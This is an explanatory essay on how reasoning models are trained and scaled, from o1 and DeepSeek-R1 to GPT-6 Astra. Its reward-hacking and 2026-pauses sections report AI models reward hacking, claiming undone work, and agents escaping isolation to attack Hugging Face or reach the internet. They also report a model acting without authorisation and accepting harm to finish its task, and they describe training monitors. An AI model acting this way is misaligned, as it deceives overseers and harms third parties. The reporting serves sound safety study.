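Selling access to a large model also lets competitors train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. In a statement quoted by Stratechery, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A developer that keeps its best model private can use it to improve its own cheaper products for a while without this risk, but gives up the direct revenue from selling it. With Fable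 5, Anthropic chose to sell the model and try to block copying by sending Opus 4.8 any request that looks like part of a distillation attempt.

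## Reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5: fast growth from a small base

OpenAI described unsupervised learning and reasoning as two complementary paradigms when it launched GPT-4.5. Unsupervised learning, meaning ever larger pretraining, had produced GPT-4.5, while reasoning had produced o1 and o3-mini. Reasoning models were then less than six months old. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December.

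By August 2025 the newer paradigm was dominant. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a single system that answers quickly or thinks for longer, depending on the request. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, and very likely took less compute to train.

### What o1 gained, and how cheaply

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The researchers fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different levels of pretraining compute, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a central estimate of ten times, with a range from no gain to a hundredfold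 gain. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

About half of Claude's gain seems to have come from longer answers. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Reasoning models therefore moved part of the cost from training to serving.

These estimates rely on few data points and on guesses about which models share a base. Figures that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published in December 2026 make the same point more directly. IT之家 lists them for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

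| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, even though the two had almost the same pretraining loss.

Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, probably because a program can check the answers. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked", but that only competitive programming and mathematics had really demonstrated it. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small on one test of fiction writing and another of guessing where a photograph was taken.

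### The small starting point

OpenAI has not said how much compute o1's reasoning training took. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* collected estimates for three models whose developers had published more:

| Model | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 | under 1% |
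| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

The R1 figure is easy to reconstruct. DeepSeek's model generated about 2 trillion tokens during this stage, and each token took two operations per active parameter to write and another six to train on. With 37 billion active parameters:

2 × 10^12 × 37 × 10^9 × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23

R1 is the best guide to how o1 was trained, because the two models had similar benchmark scores and DeepSeek started from an ordinary base model. By contrast, Nvidia and Microsoft first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by R1 and o3-mini, so they could get good results with less reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions pretraining a model. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that raising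 spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions.

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart put o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis covered. Epoch AI infers that it covered only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with one ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little total training compute could hardly do competition mathematics.

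Epoch AI counts four months between the full releases of o1 and o3. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year. But o3 came out seven months after the o1 preview, and tenfold growth every seven months is about 52-fold a year. Either way, a single jump between two models is weak evidence for a growth rate.

### How long a small stage can outgrow the whole

Suppose reasoning training uses a fraction *s* of the compute in the largest training runs. If it grows by a factor *r* each year while the largest runs grow by a factor *g*, it becomes as large as a whole run after this many years:

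t = ln(1/s) / (ln r − ln g)

Epoch AI puts the growth of the largest runs at about fourfold a year. If reasoning starts at 1% and grows tenfold every four months:

t = ln 100 / (ln 1,000 − ln 4) = 4.61 / 5.52 = 0.83 years

That is ten months. The next table gives the number of months for other assumptions.

| Starting share | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 7 months | Tenfold every 12 months |
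| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 15 | 32 | 90 |
| 1% | 10 | 22 | 60 |
| 10% | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 7.5 | 21 |

At the fastest rate, starting ten times smaller adds only five months. The growth rate of the largest runs matters even less. If they grow threefold or fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the ten months become nine and a half or ten and a half. Most of the uncertainty is in the growth rate of reasoning training, which also has the weakest evidence.

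A run can't consist entirely of reasoning training, so growth has to slow somewhat earlier. In the ten-month example, reasoning would reach half the size of a whole run after eight and a half months.

From then on, reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the largest training runs. At fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase raises scores by about the same amount, as OpenAI's and DeepSeek's early curves roughly suggest, added compute will raise scores a fifth as fast as before.

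Money sets this limit, because a company that spent $200 million on reasoning training and kept growing it 1,000-fold a year would need $200 billion a year later. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending on all its compute at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and such spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include spending on serving customers, but they suggest that fourfold was a sensible assumption.

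In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that reasoning training would probably catch up by 2026, and that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. Growth could also stall sooner if developers lacked suitable problems or needed many side experiments to learn which problems and rewards worked.

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly when reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, since the leading American developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. According to a 2025 comment in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it had almost caught up in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If that is right for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, Epoch AI's date was about right or slightly late. But the commenter is also an outsider, relying on the same scarce evidence.

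Anthropic has disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations in total to train, which provides an indirect check on how fast reinforcement learning compute has grown. That total is less than 170 times the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute had grown tenfold every four months from R1's level, it alone would have reached 10^26 operations in about nine months.

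### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before September 2024, most language models got about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. Reasoning training changed what a developer could buy at the margin. Epoch AI illustrates this with two ways of reaching roughly the same performance:

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
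| Smaller model with reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These round numbers show the size of the saving. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than the $500 million it estimates for Grok 4. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to between $170 million and $790 million.

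The saving let OpenAI make do with a smaller training run, but it could also have used the new method on a bigger one by giving GPT-4.5 itself the reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks that the methods were too immature for that, and that testing them on so large a model would have taken more time or more chips than OpenAI had.

OpenAI could also have kept the smaller model and spent the saved $180 million on more reasoning training. That would have paid for about 90 times as much training, which would have needed a correspondingly large supply of tasks. R1's 2 trillion tokens are enough for 25 million visits to a problem, at eight attempts per visit and 10,000 tokens per attempt. Ninety times as many tokens would allow more than 2 billion visits. A model can revisit the same problem, but this stops being useful once it always succeeds, and good new problems take time to design and collect.

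OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI therefore pushed reasoning training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It spent more on refinement than on the final run.

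Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period, but those runs often didn't produce the best models.

### Serving cost and missing hardware

OpenAI may have wanted a model it could afford to run. It gave GPT-5 to all users, including free ones, and a reasoning model writes far more per answer. A 10,000-token answer costs $1.50 at GPT-4.5's price of $150 per million output tokens, but 8 cents at GPT-4.1's price of $8. These prices aren't OpenAI's own costs, but a gap that wide still matters for a free product.

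Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, noting that OpenAI could have trained a larger model and then distilled it into a smaller, faster one. But OpenAI would first have had to put the larger model through reasoning training, the step that was too slow and uncertain. Distillation also makes training compute harder to compare, because it is debatable whether a small model's total should include the training of the large model whose outputs it learned from. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5 learned from GPT-4.5 in this way.

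The other rival explanation is that OpenAI lacked the chips. Transformer calculates that a GPT-5 in line with the earlier jumps between generations would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. At ordinary efficiency, that would take roughly 300,000 H100s running for 100 days, three times as many chips as the high end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. A chip shortage is a good explanation for why GPT-5 wasn't a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but it can't explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI evidently had enough chips to train a few months before.

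The hardware argument is stronger if limited to the speed of generating text, which reasoning training depends on. The LessWrong comment suggests that GPT-5 probably came too early to benefit from the faster GB200 racks. But total capacity was growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that by December the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs a month. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the training compute of GPT-4, by Andrej Karpathy's figure, that is about two GPT-4.5-sized runs a month.

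Immature methods, serving cost and unsuitable hardware are hard to separate because each is a bigger problem when a model is slow to run. Of the three, Epoch AI's account seems the best main explanation, since it also covers why OpenAI didn't put more reasoning training into the smaller model, where speed was less of a problem.

### GPT-6 Astra and the return to larger runs

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be such a large part of the budget that multiplying it would substantially increase the total. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips.

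OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Grace Blackwell chips, the kind used in the 72-chip racks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

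The published details allow a rough comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training run at 90 to 120 days and its estimated cost at $500 million to $1 billion. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times as many operations per second as an H100.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 40,000–100,000 H100s | about 100,000 Blackwells |
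| Days | 90–165 | 90–120 |
| Million H100-hours, or equivalent | 86–396 | 540–720 |

On these figures, Astra used between 1.4 and 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. The range could be wrong at either end, because Infobae doesn't explain where the duration comes from and reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more often than pretraining does. Even so, given this range and OpenAI's statement, Epoch AI's forecast is almost certainly correct.

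The forecast's success is weaker evidence about why GPT-5 was small, because someone who blamed a lack of chips would also have expected a larger run once the chips arrived. Astra was not a sudden leap either, since fourfold annual growth over 18 months gives a factor of eight, the top of the range.

The compute used for reasoning training cannot have kept growing at its early rate through Astra. If it had kept growing tenfold every four months after o3, it would have increased about 14,000-fold by September 2026. Even if o3 had used no more reinforcement learning than R1, Astra would then have needed more than 8 × 10^27 FLOP for this stage alone. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips running for 120 days at ordinary efficiency delivers about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

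### How the pace of progress changed

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by about 14 points a year since. Epoch AI calculated these rates by fitting one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that did so, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

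There was a sudden jump as well as a faster climb. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was already between 4 and 5 points above the other one, worth almost nine months of progress at the old rate. Some developers have released closely related models with and without long reasoning, and the gaps between their scores are similar:

| Models | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
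| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The match is approximate because DeepSeek used an early version of R1 to help train V3, which narrows the first gap, and because K2 Thinking came out four months after K2.

The faster rate is not all due to reasoning training. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the 14 points a year also reflect better pretraining, better data and all other improvements from 2025 and 2026. The index also leans towards mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found that two separate lines predicted later scores best on three of its four measures, but several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well.

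The timing doesn't quite match o1 either, since the April 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's earlier analysis came five months before o1 was available. That may be an effect of the method, which fits a line that can change slope but not jump, so the line has to steepen before a sudden rise. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, starting in October 2024, a date that fits o1 much better.

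We can also use the index to test the prediction that progress might slow once reasoning training had caught up. The record rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both rates are about 15 points a year, so progress did not slow over the period when growth in reasoning compute should have been falling sharply. No later model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August 2026, but two months without a new record is not unusual.

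Compute may have mattered less than the early scaling charts suggested. Epoch AI wrote in May 2025 that most of the progress in reasoning models might have come from better data and algorithms. If so, the gains could continue after compute was no longer easy to multiply.

New sources of progress also took over. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic that included unreleased models, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI's pretraining had also started to improve again, a change Mowshowitz dates to GPT-5.3, released in February 2026, half a year after GPT-5.

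## Trained models that were not ready for use: DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reward hacking and the pauses of 2026

DeepSeek-R1 was cheap to train, but it was DeepSeek's second attempt. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved competition mathematics about as well but was a poor product, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. It was unwieldy because of its behaviour, not its cost. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found much more serious behavioural faults in their own models, and both paused some of their training to deal with them.

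### Reinforcement learning without worked examples

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that imitating people would limit the ways of reasoning a model could discover. They instructed the DeepSeek-V3 base model only to write out its reasoning before its answer. A program then rewarded the model for a correct answer, or for code that passed a set of tests, and separately for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

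The training algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

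GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model, and penalises drifting too far from a recent copy of it. PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Over 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

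The training was small even by the standards of early reasoning models. Each update used 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the model would have generated only about 210 billion tokens. Epoch AI had estimated 2 trillion for R1 before DeepSeek published these details, which was probably too high.

### How DeepSeek repaired the faults

R1-Zero's reward depended only on the answer and the layout, so a chain of thought that switched languages halfway received the same reward as a clear one. The base model had been trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and those were the languages R1-Zero mixed. Its reinforcement learning also covered only reasoning tasks, which left it weak at writing and general questions.

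DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. It had the model write many answers, kept the best, and fine-tuned on these together with other material, such as writing. The whole set had about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field.
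4. It ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of requests, using reward models to score helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek tested the model after each stage (scores in per cent):

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
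| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Training on the readable examples lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered those points, but R1's science score stayed below R1-Zero's, and its score on a Chinese mathematics competition was 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. The reward for keeping to one language also slightly reduced performance in a separate test. DeepSeek accepted these losses to get a model that people could use.

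Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says this was because the model's reasoning first had to be secure. Guo and colleagues say they limited these rewards because the model began to exploit them when they were used for longer.

R1 is a good example of refinement, since DeepSeek turned a research model into a product without making it larger. But DeepSeek learned what needed fixing by running the crude recipe on a model with 671 billion parameters. R1-Zero was useful too, because DeepSeek used its reasoning to train other models.

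### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to repair a program may find a way to pass the tests without fixing it.

GRPO rewards such an attempt as if it were a real success. If 15 honest attempts fail and one dishonest attempt passes, the dishonest one gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as an honest success would have got. Hacking is therefore most likely to spread on very hard tasks, where honest successes are rare, and developers need more of these tasks as their models improve.

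Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because the model being trained can learn to fool a reward model, which is itself a neural network, and retraining the reward model takes a lot of compute. They concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning was still unsolved for tasks without a reliable check, such as writing. Fixed rules are safer for checking mathematics answers, but they offer less protection when the model is an agent that can run code, because it may be able to interfere with the checking itself.

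Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the task, so a single rate for a model means little without a description of the test. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks, or 0.7%. METR thought the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because o3 could see their scoring code.

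OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports signs of deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's thinking version, in conversations typical of ChatGPT. Deception here includes a model claiming to have done work it hadn't done, so it overlaps with reward hacking but isn't the same. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports how often models wrote code to satisfy particular tests instead of solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 did this 67% less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 69% less often.

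Both companies had changed their training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 some tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. Anthropic made its tasks harder to exploit and brought the instructions closer to what the reward measured. When the instructions and the reward don't match, a model that follows its instructions is at a disadvantage in training, so bringing them closer removes a reason to cheat.

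The best-known figures from 2026 aren't comparable with these. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. That is about 58% of the agents, but because they influenced one another, it isn't the probability that an agent working alone would do the same. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood Research also reviewed the incident and described the behaviour as score-seeking, not as part of a longer-term scheme.

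OpenAI now tracks warning signs throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that these measurements are hard to compare between models because the tasks change, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and newer models are better at recognising a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Such tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, although models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

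### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. On 18 August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns.

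OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to study the model's behaviour in smaller runs first. It wanted more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. This resembles the staged scaling recommended in the case for refinement. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment."

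Missing safeguards were part of the problem. OpenAI had monitored its frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run and test in which models used tools. Its new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It also said it was improving its reward models to catch unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about what they had done.

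OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If 87% of a run's energy went into generating attempts, as with Olmo 3, monitoring would add about 17% to the run's energy use.

In September, despite the August changes, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither report says whether the largest planned run went ahead.

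OpenAI said in November that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" (*People must remain in control of the future*). It still released GPT-6 Astra that month, so the August pause can't have delayed the model for very long.

Outsiders found the pauses hard to assess. OpenAI would not say when the August slowdown had begun or when it expected to resume its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which cites The Guardian. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed missing. METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the fixes when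 they published in October.

### Anthropic's summer pause and its January delay

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, after disclosing three incidents in July 2026. An environment is a simulated setting with tasks and rewards in which a model practises. By September most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

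Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said their training environments contributed to the trouble. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted on the live internet without authorisation. Anthropic said the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that they were real, and was willing to cause harm to complete its task.

Anthropic's later delay concerned pretraining. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

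Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was improving its training environments and pretraining data. It had also begun to check, before using major new algorithms in training, whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models.

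A delay of this kind sets progress back by less than six weeks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency grows sixfold a year, and at that rate six weeks of improvement would make the same compute about 23% more effective. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It would probably gain less than 23%, because it had moved so many researchers to other work.

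Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining starts. It adds that the delay wasn't news, because Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing had mentioned it on 26 October, and that the company's products had continued to appear on schedule. Even this critic still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which the public evidence can't rule out.

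According to Tech Trenches, the filing gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay and did not mention alignment. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that the model behaved badly than OpenAI's August pause, since a developer would also need to guard the weights of a well-behaved model. More broadly, Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

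### Whether slower scaling would have prevented the faults

Reward hacking doesn't seem to depend on how fast a developer works. It occurs whenever a reward differs from what the developer wants and the model can find the difference. DeepSeek encountered it within a few hundred updates, in a project that was tiny by 2026 standards. Several companies have also had trouble with agents. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* notes that since July Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had prohibited. These reports are limited evidence about the effect of pace, because all four companies were moving fast and using similar methods, and no developer has trained an equally capable model slowly for comparison.

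Pace probably had more effect on the consequences. OpenAI put most of its new isolation and monitoring in place within weeks, and nothing suggests that it couldn't have done so before the Hugging Face attack. If those safeguards had been in place in July, the agents might have tried just as hard to raise their scores but not reached another company's systems.

More time at small scale would not have been enough, though. OpenAI's engineers had missed the flaws that its agents found in September, and a weaker model might have missed them too. OpenAI also warns that a test environment may seem realistic to one generation of models but artificial to the next, and that evidence of good behaviour may not carry over. A developer has to look for reward hacking again each time its models become more capable, whereas DeepSeek could fix R1-Zero's mixed languages once.

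## Experiments on how reinforcement learning improves with compute

Even with a reward that models can't exploit, reasoning training is worth scaling only if a reasonable amount of extra compute keeps raising scores. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that raising scores takes a very large amount of extra compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on small models in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and found that the gain from extra compute depends heavily on the training recipe.

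### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the score against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. In both, the score rose roughly in a straight line over about a hundredfold increase in compute, shown on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI later published a longer training curve that ran from o1 to o3.

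| Compute increased | Increase | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference (o1) | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (o1 to o3) | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. At 15.5 points, it takes about 7,400 times. Ord treats the training line as half as steep as the inference line and rounds to four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times. With that slope, training compute must grow by the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain, so 10 times the training compute improves the score about as much as 3 times the inference compute.

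A comparison of o1 and o3 supports this. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Better pretraining is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss, according to figures published by Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. GPT-5 also needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks, but that fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it had.

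Reinforcement learning's poor returns on compute mattered little while it was a tiny part of training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up without greatly increasing total training compute.

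He also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the gain from a whole GPT generation, which used to require 100 times more pretraining. Two older studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. He doubles those three tenfold increases to six, which means a million times more reinforcement learning. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a similar trade-off, in which each tenfold cut in training requires about 1.4 tenfold increases in inference, or roughly 25 times as much.

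The million-fold estimate is very uncertain, because small errors in a slope become large errors in the multiple. If the slopes in the table are taken literally, the training line is 1.8 times shallower than the inference line, rather than 2 times, and the estimate falls to about 290,000-fold. A developer whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining could not afford either increase.

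### One signal per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord had already given a reason to expect poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes up to 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

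In reasoning training, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it passed or failed. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries this much information:

bits per attempt = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the yield per token is about 3 million times less than pretraining.

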